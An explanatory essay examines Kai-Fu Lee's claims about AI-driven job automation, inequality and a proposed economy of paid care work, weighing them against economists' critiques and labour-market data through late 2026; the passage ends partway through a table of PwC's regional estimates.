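# Kai-Fu Lee on AI, jobs, inequality and an economy of care

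## Kai-Fu Lee, his illness and the case he made in 2018

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwan-born computer scientist and venture capitalist who runs an investment firm in Beijing and once headed Google's business in China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), his first book in English, and in related essays and talks, he argued that artificial intelligence of a kind already in use could do close to half of American jobs within ten to twenty years. The gains would go to a small number of people and companies, mostly in the United States and China, and many of those who lost their work would also lose their sense of purpose. Lee says that having cancer led him to propose a new social contract under which governments pay people to look after one another, serve their communities and study.

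### From speech recognition to venture capital

Lee took up AI as a second-year student at Columbia University and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, according to Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*. In *We Are Here To Create* (2018), an essay for the website Edge, he recalls hoping to learn how the brain works by reproducing its abilities in a computer. Older researchers had tried to write down human knowledge as "if this, then that" rules, but failed because there were too many. Lee's doctoral system instead learned from recorded speech, using a statistical method called the hidden Markov model, and could recognize speech from new speakers. Results improved for about a decade and then levelled off.

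He then worked at Apple, SGI (a computer maker) and Microsoft, where he founded a research laboratory in Beijing, before becoming president of Google China. He left Google in September 2009 and founded Sinovation Ventures the same year. The firm managed $1.7 billion at the time of his 2018 TED talk. A later speaker biography from HKIAS, a research institute in Hong Kong, gives the figure as $3 billion.

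AI was Sinovation's biggest area of investment, and much of the money went into the automation Lee warns about. In a New York talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he listed companies he had funded that make an automated fruit picker, a fast-food outlet without cooks or cashiers, and a $300,000 dishwashing machine. He said a restaurant that employs five dishwashers would earn back the machine's price in a year and a half. Through these investments he saw firsthand what businesses were buying, but he also had a financial interest in the belief that automation was about to spread.

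Lee later founded the start-up 01.AI, which at first trained its own large AI models. He stopped competing to build them after the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. 01.AI now adapts models whose weights others have published and sells them to companies along with data software. In an interview by 宋 (2026), *对话李开复*, Lee said that the chief executives he meets care about revenue, profit, growth and risk, and have little interest in installing more software. By then, 01.AI's contracts for 2026 had reached 1.5 billion yuan, three times its orders for 2025. The company is aiming for a Hong Kong stock listing in 2027, according to Chang (2026) in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*. In October 2026 it secured hundreds of millions of yuan from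 state-backed investors, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

### What Lee meant by AI

When Lee wrote about AI in 2018, he nearly always meant deep learning, a method in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. His favourite example was a lender. An engineer picks one measurable goal, such as minimising the share of loans that go unpaid, and feeds the system records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The system adjusts a huge number of internal values, arranged in many layers, until its predictions fit the outcomes. Because it has so many layers, nobody has to tell it which facts matter. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the battery level of an applicant's phone is slightly correlated with repayment, something no loan officer would think to ask about. Each new loan gives the system another record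 to learn from.

Sinovation had invested in such a lender, Smart Finance. Lee writes in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, an undated essay on his firm's website, that the company lost money at first because so many borrowers defaulted. In less than two years, it had accumulated enough data for its bad-loan rate to drop sharply, and it expected to make about 30 million loans that year, deciding each in seconds.

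Lee was explicit about the method's limits. A deep-learning system needs far more examples than a person, who learns to recognise people from perhaps hundreds of faces, while the system does best with billions. It also works in only one domain at a time, and a person has to supply the goal. For these reasons he called it narrow AI, in contrast to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* (2018), an essay he adapted from the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, AGI means a system that can handle the full range of tasks a human brain does. The *Blueprint* essay adds self-awareness, feelings and desires to the definition. The difference matters for an argument about employment, since a machine could in principle do every task in an office without feeling anything.

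Lee's next premise was that AI's big discovery had already been made, and that what remained was to apply it to one industry after another. In the Edge essay, he counts one breakthrough the size of deep learning in sixty years of AI research, and says that most of the underlying ideas existed in the 1980s, when researchers lacked the data and computing power to make them work. He thought applications of a single invention were spreading rapidly, much as electricity made thousands of appliances possible without anyone expecting an "electricity 2.0", and that from outside this could be mistaken for exponential progress in AI.

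Lee argued that AGI, by contrast, would need several more breakthroughs, and that nobody could predict when they would come. His book puts AGI "many decades, if not centuries" away and allows that it may never come. AI and Faith's review of the book, also titled *AI Superpowers*, quotes the passage at length. In 2020 he repeated in Project Syndicate that researchers knew of no algorithm for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. He was more cautious at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said only that he was "pretty confident" machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years. He also granted there that his assumption that there would be no second breakthrough like deep learning "may very well be wrong".

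This is why he put job losses ahead of machine takeover as a concern. Elon Musk fears a superintelligence beyond human control, while utopians hope such a system will cure every disease. Both outcomes require AGI, so Lee set them aside. He thought mass automation needed no new breakthrough. In the Edge essay, he reasons as an investor from the same premise, advising scientists to look for the next algorithm while entrepreneurs and venture capitalists make money from the present one.

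If Lee underestimated the pace of discovery, his warning about jobs would still hold or become stronger, because further breakthroughs would only add to the tasks machines can do. His remedy is more vulnerable, because it depends on machines remaining unable to do some work, above all caring work.

### The argument in four steps

Lee's *Wall Street Journal* essay is the most concise version of the book's argument. In it, he describes a crisis of "jobs, inequality and meaning" and proposes a way out.

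Lee answers the usual reassurance, that new technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed, by arguing that most inventions are too small to tell us anything about AI. He counts only three in the past three centuries that changed hundreds of tasks at once: the steam engine, electrification and information technology. The first two did add jobs, partly because factories split one craftsman's work into simple tasks for dozens of people. Information technology has a worse record, and Lee notes that economists often blame it for lost factory jobs and wider income gaps in the United States. He expects AI to do worse still, because it can take over a task completely, it affects mental as well as physical work, and countries around the world are adopting it at once, whereas the Industrial Revolution took centuries to spread.

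Lee argues that AI will increase inequality even where no jobs disappear. A company with more data builds a better product, which attracts more users and therefore more data, until one firm takes most of the market. The jobs that AI cannot easily do are at both ends of the pay scale and include chief executives and home-care nurses, but the nurses will have to compete with everyone machines have displaced from other work. Lee also expects the United States and China to collect most of the profit.

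Lee also expects people to lose their sense of meaning. He says industrial society taught them to measure their worth by their work, and software will now outdo them at skills they spent a lifetime acquiring. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that if governments simply give money to people without jobs, some will retire happily and some will retrain, but many will become depressed, with results including suicide and drug abuse.

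The fourth step depends on this one. A government could address unemployment and inequality by taxing the winners and paying everyone a universal basic income, a regular cash sum with no conditions. In the Edge essay, Lee concedes that a scheme like this might make up for lost wages. But he considers cash insufficient because people would also lose meaning, so he proposes a social contract built on care, with a government salary for people who do care work or community service or who study.

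He seems to have settled on the details during 2018. He ends his Edge essay, from March, by admitting that he does not have the solutions, and in it he names creativity before love as a possible reason for human existence. By September he had worked out the salary and made love central to his argument.

### "The wisdom of cancer"

A chapter called "The wisdom of cancer" comes between the book's chapter on the jobs crisis and its "blueprint" for living with AI. In September 2013 doctors told Lee that he had stage-four lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A scan showed more than twenty tumours, and he believed he might have only months to live.

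Lee has told the story many times, always as a confession. He writes in the book that he had run his life as "a kind of optimization algorithm" to maximise his personal influence. He gave his family just enough time to keep them from complaining, and woke at two and at five every night to answer e-mail from America. Salon's *How cancer changed this former Google exec’s views on AI and medicine* (2018) reports that when an operation forced him to lie flat for two weeks, he had a metal crane built to hold a monitor above his pillow and was back at work within hours. After the diagnosis, none of this seemed worthwhile to him. His father had died before Lee told him that he loved him, his mother had dementia and no longer knew her son, and his children had grown up. During chemotherapy he read a book by Bronnie Ware on the regrets of the dying, and took from it that nobody wished they had worked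 harder.

Treatment put the cancer into remission. Lee also learned that his case was less grave than his first doctor had thought, and he told Salon that the stage of his type of lymphoma had no real correlation with survival. He took this as one more reason to let AI help with diagnosis. He moved closer to his mother, began travelling with his wife and cut his working hours.

Lee himself links his illness to AI policy. In the *Blueprint* essay he says that his proposal "would never have come to me" while he was living like an automaton. He had pursued a single measurable goal, as a deep-learning system does, and the prospect of death made him see that it was the wrong goal. Scheduling a machine for shutdown and then cancelling it would not lead to a similar change.

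Some readers did not see why a book about technology and China included Lee's cancer story. The economist Preston McAfee, who has worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, warmly recommends the book but writes in *Review of AI Superpowers* that the story "seems out of place" and calls it "almost a Hollywood movie moment". The reviewer for AI and Faith disagreed and thought that Lee's vision of the future came directly from his own transformation.

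McAfee has a point if the chapter is supposed to be evidence, because one executive's illness can't show how many loan officers will lose their jobs. But Lee also uses the chapter to get from the third step to the fourth. He had mistaken work for the meaning of life and found something better, so perhaps a whole society can. That is a large generalisation from one man. Lee was rich, kept his career and chose to work less, whereas a truck driver whose job disappears loses both the wage and the role without choosing to.

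### The TED talk

The best-known short version of all this is Lee's TED2018 talk, *How AI can save our humanity* (Lee, 2018). It opens in a hospital at eleven o'clock on 16 December 1991. His wife was twelve hours into a difficult labour with their first child, and Lee was looking at his watch because he was due to present his speech technology to Apple's chief executive. He told the audience that he would have left if the baby had not come within the hour. His daughter arrived at 11:30. In the book, as Salon retells it, he was still weighing the choice when the doctors decided on an immediate caesarean, and he admits that he "likely would have chosen the meeting". The presentation went brilliantly. Apple announced the work at TED in 1992, and Lee thought he had made one of the great discoveries in AI. He said in the talk that it turned out to be a minor one, more like finding a small island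 off Portugal than finding America.

He then turns to deep learning, which he demonstrates with a synthetic Donald Trump praising AI in English and then in Chinese. He says America led the era of discovery and China leads the era of implementation, thanks to enormous amounts of data and start-ups whose staff work "996", from nine to nine, six days a week. He cites a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI will add $16 trillion to the world's output by 2030, and warns that over fifteen years it will gradually replace drivers, telephone sales staff and even radiologists.

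Lee's main claim in the talk is that the loss of meaning is more serious than the loss of jobs. He describes himself as the "prime and willing victim" of the work ethic, shows the scan of his tumours, and says he now usually works "965". He concludes that love is why people exist, and that AI has none. He uses a chart with creativity on one axis and compassion on the other to show how people and machines might divide the work. He calls for many more social workers and caregivers, ten times as many teachers, and paid careers in keeping old people company or schooling children at home.

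Lee leaves two parts of the September essay out of the talk. He doesn't mention the gap between rich and poor, and he names "newfound wealth" as the source of the new careers without explaining who would collect it or pay it out. He ends by calling AI "serendipity", saying that it has come to free people from routine jobs and remind them what makes them human, and that they should embrace it and love one another.

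## The forecast that AI could do 40 to 50 percent of jobs

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee predicted that within fifteen years AI would be technically capable of replacing 40 to 50 percent of jobs in the United States. This is his best-known number, and people often repeat it as a forecast of unemployment, though it is about what machines will be able to do. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor guessed that reviewers would concentrate on this prediction, which he described as being about "technical ability".

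A job is automatable, in Lee's sense, if a machine could do its work, whether or not the employer buys one. Displacement means that a particular person loses a job to a machine, though that person may find another within weeks. Net unemployment is the share of people who want work and have none, after new jobs are counted. Lee's figure for net unemployment is much lower than his figure for automatable jobs. Robert Atkinson, reviewing the book for the New York Journal of Books, reports it as 20 to 25 percent. Lee reached it by roughly halving the share of automatable jobs to allow for regulation, inertia and the new jobs AI would create, but it would still match unemployment in the worst years of the Great Depression.

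### How the wording has changed

Lee has been less careful elsewhere. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and he later gave a timeframe of ten years (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). His undated essay *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* begins with the estimate that roughly half of all jobs "will disappear in the next decade". In his 2018 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said that half the world's jobs were in danger and that the date was debatable.

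Journalists have added to the confusion. After Lee appeared on the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2019, Futurism reported that AI "will displace" 40 percent of the world's workers within fifteen years. ITPro's *AI expert claims 40% of jobs could be automated within 15 years* reported the same interview as a claim that 40 percent of jobs "could be automated". Lee returned to the book's meaning in 2020, in *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) describes his latest revision, which comes from an interview shown at a Fortune conference in Macau.

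| Date | Jobs covered | Wording | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% of human jobs | AI will "probably replace" them | 2027 | Ma |
| Undated | About half of all jobs | They "will disappear" | Within a decade | Lee |
| 2018, the book | 40–50% in the US | AI will have the "technical ability" to eliminate them | 2033 | McGregor |
| 2018, interview | About 50% worldwide | They are "in danger" | 15, 20 or 30 years | IEEE Spectrum |
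| 2019 | 40% worldwide | AI "will displace" the workers | 2034 | Futurism |
| 2020 | 40–50% of "our jobs" | AI and automation "will be able to do" them | 2033 | Lee |
| March 2024 | The 2017 forecast of 50% | "uncannily accurate" | 2027 | Ma |
| 2 December 2026 | More than 40% | 40% is "a very conservative estimate" | No new date | Ganglani |

The 2017 version of the forecast has about a year left, and employment would now have to collapse for it to come true. When Lee called it "uncannily accurate", his evidence was that people who had thought him too aggressive came to agree with him once generative AI arrived. Their change of opinion doesn't show how many jobs had been lost. He had a better reason in December 2026, when he said that large language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had improved faster than he predicted. But this supports only the claim about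 what AI can do.

### How Lee arrived at the number

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that published estimates ranged from 9 percent to about 46 percent of jobs over the next ten or twelve years, and that he tended towards the higher ones. The estimates in two well-known studies span almost exactly that range.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the high figure in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether a computer could completely do each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of how much an occupation depends on abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.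 Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might be automatable in perhaps a decade or two, but did not predict how many would disappear.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected, in a 2016 paper for the OECD, that people with the same job title do different tasks. One bookkeeper works alone with a spreadsheet, while another spends hours with clients. They used a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, and estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. With the same 70 percent threshold, only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The gap between the two estimates comes mostly from whether to judge a whole occupation or each worker's own mix of tasks, since the two teams hardly disagreed about what computers could do.

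In his book, Lee starts from a figure between the two, the consulting firm PwC's estimate that 38 percent of American jobs were at high risk, and adds about ten percentage points. He told the Council that most think tanks pictured one robot replacing one cashier or one cook. He said they overlooked companies that rebuild an industry without the staff, and that the United States and China were both pushing the technology forward.

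His example is Smart Finance, a lender Sinovation had backed, which approves or refuses loans through a phone app. If enough borrowers switch to the app, banks lose the business and their loan officers lose their jobs, even if no bank replaces them with AI. Lee said the app's default rate was much lower than the banks'.

The example shows how displacement could happen without any employer deciding to automate, but it's a poor reason for adding ten points. Frey and Osborne had already given loan officers a 98 percent chance of automation, so an occupation-based count includes them however they lose their jobs. Smart Finance's millions of loans a year also can't all be work taken from bank staff, because they are very small and a bank might never have made many of them.

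Lee also argues that AI will spread too quickly, and told IEEE Spectrum that he would accept the usual reassurance about new jobs "if we had enough time". Electricity took more than a century to spread, which gave people time to invent new kinds of work, but AI would allow about one generation. Once an AI system is running, it costs little more than servers, power and bandwidth, so competition forces every firm to adopt the technology.

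American employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, equal to 3.4 percent of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million people, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. That implies about 159 million jobs. Losing 45 percent of them over fifteen years would add nearly 5 million layoffs a year, about a quarter more than normal. The labour market copes with turnover on that scale, but only because most people who leave a job can find a similar one. A loan officer can't move to the bank across the street if it is closing the same department. Lee adds in his essay on basic income that people who retrain may well choose another occupation that is about to disappear.

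### Which jobs he thought were safe

In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, Lee sorted jobs by how much creativity or strategy they require and how much contact with people they involve. Fast-food preparers and insurance adjusters do repetitive work with little social contact, so he expected AI to take over their jobs entirely. He expected bartenders and doctors to lose many of their core tasks but keep the part that involves talking to people. He thought jobs from social worker to chief executive were safe because they require "creativity, strategy and sociability" well beyond AI's abilities.

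He based this on the limits of deep learning. Because of those limits, he said at the Council, AI could not handle diplomacy or a trade war, invent a new drug or create a new style of painting.

By December 2026 Lee had reversed half of this map. He said the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", and he named analysis, brainstorming, much of execution, and strategy, which had been one of his safest categories. He has not given up on creativity altogether. At a book event in Beijing that August, he told a reporter that the human advantage lies in the "right brain" and in doing things that data cannot predict, according to 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI时代，人的优势在“右脑”，做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026). This kind of creativity is hard to distinguish from the brainstorming he considers at risk.

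Managers keep a place on the new map because AI, Lee now says, "can't take accountability". Every consequential task therefore needs a person who directs the AI workers and answers to the board and shareholders. That could protect a job even where AI is more capable than the person. It may not protect many jobs, since Lee also imagines a company adding 10,000 AI workers at once.

The change also affects how to judge his forecast. In 2018 his examples of endangered work included driving trucks, washing dishes and picking fruit, all of which need machines that can move and handle objects. If AI reaches 40 percent by being able to do the work of analysts and strategists instead, Lee will have predicted the total correctly but misidentified many of the jobs.

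### Economists' objections

Atkinson accuses Lee of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that each job automated is lost for good. He argues that companies automate to save money, and the savings go into lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money, and other businesses hire workers to meet the added demand. He says that most legitimate studies put the share of jobs replaced at 10 to 25 percent and unemployment below 8 percent.

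The charge isn't quite fair. In his essay on basic income, Lee says that AI will increase consumer spending, and with it demand for personal services. In 2020 he added that AI would create jobs nobody could yet imagine. He disputes how fast this will happen, and Atkinson's two hundred years of history can't settle that, because Lee argues that AI spreads faster than anything in that period. Atkinson's argument also depends on businesses meeting the new demand by hiring people. They had little choice when machines could do only a few things, but as AI becomes more general, it can do more of the new work too.

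McAfee agreed with Atkinson that there is no apparent end to what people want done, but he asked whether AI would complement skilled workers or replace them with less skilled ones. A bulldozer replaces hundreds of people with shovels and needs a driver with more skill than any of them, so it complements skill and tends to raise wages. The cotton gin needed workers with less skill than those it replaced. McAfee thought AI would be more like the bulldozer, citing Lee's own description of deep learning as able to do only one narrow thing at a time. If that is right, a tax accountant will use AI as a tool, and nobody will send their documents to an AI instead of an accountant.

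This argument relied on a limit that no longer applies. One language model can now read the documents, work out the tax and answer the client's questions. McAfee's distinction is still useful, but we now have to check each job to see which side of it the job falls on.

On a panel with Lee, Stanford economist Susan Athey and Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, agreed with him that AI was narrow and that success at the board game Go would not carry over easily to commercial problems, according to Stanford AI Lab. Lee repeated his estimate of about 50 percent, this time over "the coming decades". He and Athey called for government support for retraining, while Brynjolfsson wanted entrepreneurs to invent new kinds of jobs that depend more on creativity than on routine. Lee now lists brainstorming among the tasks most at risk, which makes Brynjolfsson's advice harder to follow.

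McAfee's point about serious mistakes has lasted better. He observed that AI had succeeded in search, advertising and customer chat, where an error wastes a few moments, and expected it to spread slowly wherever an error could kill someone or ruin a firm. He also expected vandals to keep finding ways to fool it, as spammers do with e-mail filters. He was too pessimistic about driverless cars, which now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But they arrived much later than the "couple of years" Lee had suggested, and Lee conceded much of McAfee's general point in his remark about accountability.

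McAfee also found it ironic that Lee, who so insists on the value of data, made forecasts with "no data whatsoever behind them". That is too harsh, since Lee began with published studies. But those studies rest on experts' guesses about what computers will be able to do, and the ten points Lee added are also a guess.

### The evidence up to December 2026

The American labour market shows no sign of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate can fall because people stop looking for work, but the share of adults in work has barely changed since January. New claims for unemployment benefit have averaged about 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

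Young workers are the most likely exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and rose by about 10 percent in the other. The exposed group is 19 percent smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the other (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

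Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The difference comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. The losses are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. So McAfee's bulldozer and cotton gin examples may both apply, one to beginners and the other to experienced workers.

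Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they note that it shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

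Other researchers have found less evidence that AI is affecting employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both results could be true if graduates who miss out on jobs in occupations exposed to AI find work elsewhere. In October, the Yale Budget Lab, which regularly tracks AI and employment, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

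Layoff figures don't include jobs that employers never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would imply. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would amount to about 1 percent of American jobs.

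Lee's best defence is that it's too early to tell. Goldman Sachs economists expect larger effects after 2027, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. He points out that routine jobs disappeared in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. If AI follows that pattern, low unemployment in a growing economy is weak evidence against Lee's forecast.

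The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu disagrees with Lee about capability as well. IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 essay he estimated that AI could technically automate about 20 percent of work, but that slow adoption would hold the real figure to about 5 percent within ten years. The 20 percent is the proper comparison with Lee's 40 to 50 percent, though people often use the 5 percent. Acemoglu argues that AI performs worse in real workplaces, where engineers spend long hours fixing the code it writes, than in laboratories. He admits that his 5 percent is only an estimate.

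The consulting firm McKinsey expects far more disruption than Acemoglu does, but no shortage of jobs. It projects that the United States will lose about 36 million jobs and create 41 million by 2035. The lost jobs equal about 23 percent of today's total, roughly half the share Lee thought could be automated. The underlying report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupations. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. This supports Lee's worry that people can't change occupations as fast as the work changes, even when there are enough jobs.

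### What would count as failure by 2033

The net unemployment forecast is the easiest to test. For unemployment to reach 20 percent by the end of 2033, nearly 28 million more Americans would have to be unemployed than in November 2026, an increase of about 4 million a year. The forecast will have failed if the rate is still below 10 percent at the end of 2033 and the share of adults in work is close to today's 59.3 percent. A recession before then would test the forecast more fairly than the past few years have.

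Unemployment figures can't refute the claim about capability. A reasonable test would count the people in the American workforce of 2018 whose whole job a system on the market can do reliably, in ordinary conditions, for no more than they cost to employ. If they make up clearly less than 40 percent of that workforce, Lee was wrong, however impressive AI has become. The tester should decide beforehand whether to count a job when a machine can do most of its tasks but not all. That choice explains much of the gap between the estimates of 47 percent and 9 percent, and it could determine the result of this test too.

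## Inequality within and between countries

In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, Lee called AI "inherently monopolistic" and warned of a society divided between a "plutocratic AI elite" and everyone else. He treated income inequality within countries separately from the gap between rich and poor countries, which he thought would probably be the hardest to close.

### The data feedback loop

Lee begins his argument about incomes with the data feedback loop, in which more data improves a product, the better product attracts more users, and those users generate more data. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the New York Times in June 2017, he adds that data attracts talented engineers, who improve the product further. A rival with an equally good algorithm but fewer users falls further behind each year, and the leader takes most of the profit.

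He also expected huge profits for companies that merely use AI, such as an Uber without drivers or an Apple without factory workers. The loop doesn't explain those profits. If Uber's competitors can buy driverless cars too, they will cut fares until passengers get most of the saving. Uber keeps the saving only if its rivals can't get the technology, so its profits depend largely on how many companies supply it.

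McAfee thought there would be plenty of competition among AI companies. Lee names seven AI giants in his book (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). McAfee replied, "Seven is a lot!", because many fairly competitive industries have four or five companies. He expected the seven to compete to sell AI to everyone else, which would keep other industries competitive too.

McAfee also argued that data matters more in some businesses than in others. He granted that it is decisive in web search, because people keep looking for new songs and videos, and the search engine with the most users learns first what they want. But a labelled photo of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful to an AI system after fifty years as when it was new, so a newcomer has time to collect enough photos. Atkinson added that one more picture of a cat helps a system trained on a million much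 more than one trained on a billion. The loop is therefore strongest where data becomes outdated quickly and a product constantly needs more.

Language models fit Lee's description less well than search engines do. They learn largely from text that many companies can collect, and neither OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nor DeepSeek was among the seven. But training them takes enormous computing power, which few companies can afford, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for much of it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations body for trade and development, notes that 100 companies paid for 40 percent of the world's business research in 2022. A few companies could still dominate AI, but because of the cost of computing power rather than the reason Lee gave.

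### Whether competition passes the gains on

Atkinson's broader objection is that companies have not kept the gains from earlier technology. He points out that the rate of business profit has hardly changed in fifty years, while productivity has more than doubled. He credits competition, which forces firms to pass savings on to customers, and expects the same in transport, health care and finance.

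Research on mark-ups, the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, challenges his premise. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger calculated that the average mark-up of listed American firms rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, and average profits from 1 to 8 percent of sales. The median firm's mark-up did not change, and firms at the top account for the rise, roughly as Lee's argument would predict. But economists dispute the size of the rise, and James Traina found only a modest increase after he counted marketing and management among firms' running costs.

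Labour's share of national income has also fallen in the United States. David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), attribute part of the fall to a shift of sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, which pay out a smaller share of their revenue in wages. Such firms may win customers by charging less, so Atkinson can be right that consumers gain even if workers get a smaller share. These findings weaken Atkinson's claim about competition, but we can't learn much about AI from them because most of these changes happened before deep learning spread through business.

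### Safe jobs at both ends of the pay scale

Lee's other premise about incomes is that the safe jobs lie at both ends of the pay scale, with jobs such as attorney near the top and hairstylist near the bottom. He expected the pay gap between them to widen because some of these jobs are much easier to enter than others. A cashier who loses her job would need years of study to become an attorney, so attorneys face little new competition. She could learn to cut hair much sooner, and so could thousands of others, which holds down hairstylists' pay. In the 2017 essay, Lee asks, "How many bartenders does a society really need?" Demand for such work may not grow enough to absorb everyone who turns to it.

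This crowding would happen only if many workers were displaced, and American unemployment figures do not yet show that. Highly paid jobs also look less safe than they did. Lee now counts analysis and strategy among the work most at risk, and analysis is a large part of an attorney's job. If he is right, owning shares will protect people more than a high salary will.

An IMF working paper by Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, supports part of each version. In their economic model, highly skilled workers gain the most among employees because AI complements their work, as Lee thought in 2018. But national income also shifts from wages to capital, which favours older households with assets over younger ones that live on their pay. These results depend on the model's assumption that AI complements skill.

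### How poorer countries become dependent

In the 2017 essay, Lee says that the United States and China can probably pay to support displaced workers by taxing their own AI companies, but that in other countries the profits from AI go abroad. He expected American companies to win the rich markets and some developing ones, and Chinese companies to win most of the developing world. He told The China Project, in *‘Go into a field with human-to-human interaction’*, that Chinese firms were supplying technology to local partners in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa, so that customers there would use Chinese AI under a local name.

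Other governments would then have to support people who had lost their jobs, with no AI giants to tax and less income tax revenue. Countries with growing populations would be worst off, because they would have more displaced workers. The only alternative to mass poverty Lee saw was for a poor country to become the "economic dependent" of whichever power supplied most of its AI, accepting welfare payments in return for letting that power's companies keep profiting from its users. In the Edge essay, Lee calls such a country a "vassal state". He also thought some governments might lose control and their countries fall into anarchy.

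Lee writes in his book that China does not intend to use AI for colonization of this kind. McAfee thought the sentence read as if it had been added to please a censor. Lee's argument doesn't require a colonial plan, since the poor country itself asks for the arrangement.

Lee also argues in the book that automation closes the usual way out of poverty for poor countries. He explains this most fully in a 2018 Bloomberg column, which TechCentral republished. China grew by offering cheap factory labour and then moving to more advanced goods. India attracted call centres and software testing with cheap, English-speaking office workers. Both relied on routine work, which AI does well. A company that no longer needs cheap labour can bring the work home. Lee thought China would probably be the last large country to escape poverty through factory work.

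Acemoglu expects AI to automate much less work than Lee does, but he shares this worry. In a Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu (2020) wrote that AI designed to replace labour has "even more ominous" implications for developing countries, because cheap labour is still what most of them have to offer. UNCTAD agrees about the danger, but says AI could reverse the trend if companies designed it to help workers instead of replacing them. India's route now looks more exposed than China's, because language models can already answer customers and test software, while a robot that sews clothes as cheaply as a worker in Bangladesh is harder to build.

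Lee overstates his claim about taxes. A government can tax a foreign company's sales even when it can't tax its profits. France introduced such a tax on large digital companies in 2019, and Britain did the same in 2020. The United States responded by threatening tariffs, and a small, poor country would find it harder to resist such pressure. Lee dismissed Europe's antitrust fines on American companies as an unsustainable way of collecting money from them.

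He was more hopeful in the Bloomberg column. He advised poor countries to build up tourism, elderly care and other personal services, and to train their best students to start local AI companies. He wrote that a lending algorithm trained on American credit reports would be useless in Ethiopia, because borrowers there don't have credit cards or ordinary mortgages. McAfee makes a similar argument against Lee: if the Chinese market is as unusual as Lee describes in the book, its data will be of little use abroad. If data from one country is of little use in another, an Ethiopian lender has a real chance of competing, and the American and Chinese lead in data is less of a threat. But a Chinese supplier might use the local partnerships Lee discusses to gather Ethiopian data.

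### PwC's $15.7 trillion

Lee's main figure for the gap between countries comes from PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017). He writes in the Bloomberg column that AI will generate $15.7 trillion in wealth by 2030 and that 70 percent of it will go to the United States and China. PwC divides the gain by region as follows.

| Region | Extra output in 2030 | Increase in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | $7.0 trillion | 26.1% |
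| North America | $3.7 trillion | 14.5% |
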